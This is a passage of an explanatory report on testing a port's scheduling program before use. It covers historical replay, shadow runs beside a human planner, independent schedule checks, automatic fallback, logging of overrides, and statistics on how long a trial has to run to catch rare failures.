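1. Replay past days. Give the program only what the port knew at each moment, and let the delays and new requests arrive as they did on the day. Compare it with the old rule by the average, the number of worse days and the worst 5 percent. This reveals bad days that the average hides, and programs that run out of time. In the TAILOR study, many programs for choosing server locations exceeded their time limit on new cases. If the port uses a portfolio, the replay must include the selector's wrong choices.
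2. Run the program beside the human planner. Nobody acts on its schedules yet, but the planner marks anything they would refuse to do and explains why. This reveals unwritten rules, such as the one about hazardous cargo, which the port can then add to the checker.
3. Check every schedule before release, using separate code and the latest data. This reveals infeasible schedules, including those that were feasible an hour ago but use a tug that has since broken down.
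4. Keep the old rule as a fallback, and use it automatically if the program crashes, runs late or returns a schedule that fails the check. A record of how often this happens reveals an unreliable program. The port should also practice switching, because an old rule that nobody has updated may not know about a new berth.
5. Log every override, with the planner's reason and what happened afterward. Repeated overrides for the same reason reveal a missing rule or a bad estimate of service times.
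6. Retest when traffic, equipment or rules change. This reveals programs that suited only the old conditions. TAILOR's certificates also stop applying when the mix of cases changes.

The checker can also be tested in step 1 by running it on schedules that the port carried out. If it rejects one, either the records are wrong or a constraint is stricter than the real rule.

A short trial beside the planner isn't enough to find rare failures. If a program fails badly on one day in 100, independently each day, a 30-day trial has a 74 percent chance of missing the problem. The port would need about 300 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Replaying several years of records is much faster, but it can't show how planners would react to the schedules.

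On days when the port knows all the jobs in advance, it can also run both the old rule and the new program and use the better feasible schedule. It still has to replay days with breakdowns and late ships.

Park recommends measuring how often staff override the AI, but few overrides may mean either that the schedules are good or that planners have stopped looking at them closely. Occasionally giving planners a deliberately flawed schedule, which the port never carries out, would help to tell the difference.

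Park also recommends tracking waiting times, turnaround times and safety incidents against a baseline that allows for changes in traffic and season. If a port introduces a program just before its quiet season, waits will probably fall even if the program doesn't help. Once the program has passed the earlier steps, the port could alternate weekly between the old rule and the new program and compare weeks with similar traffic.
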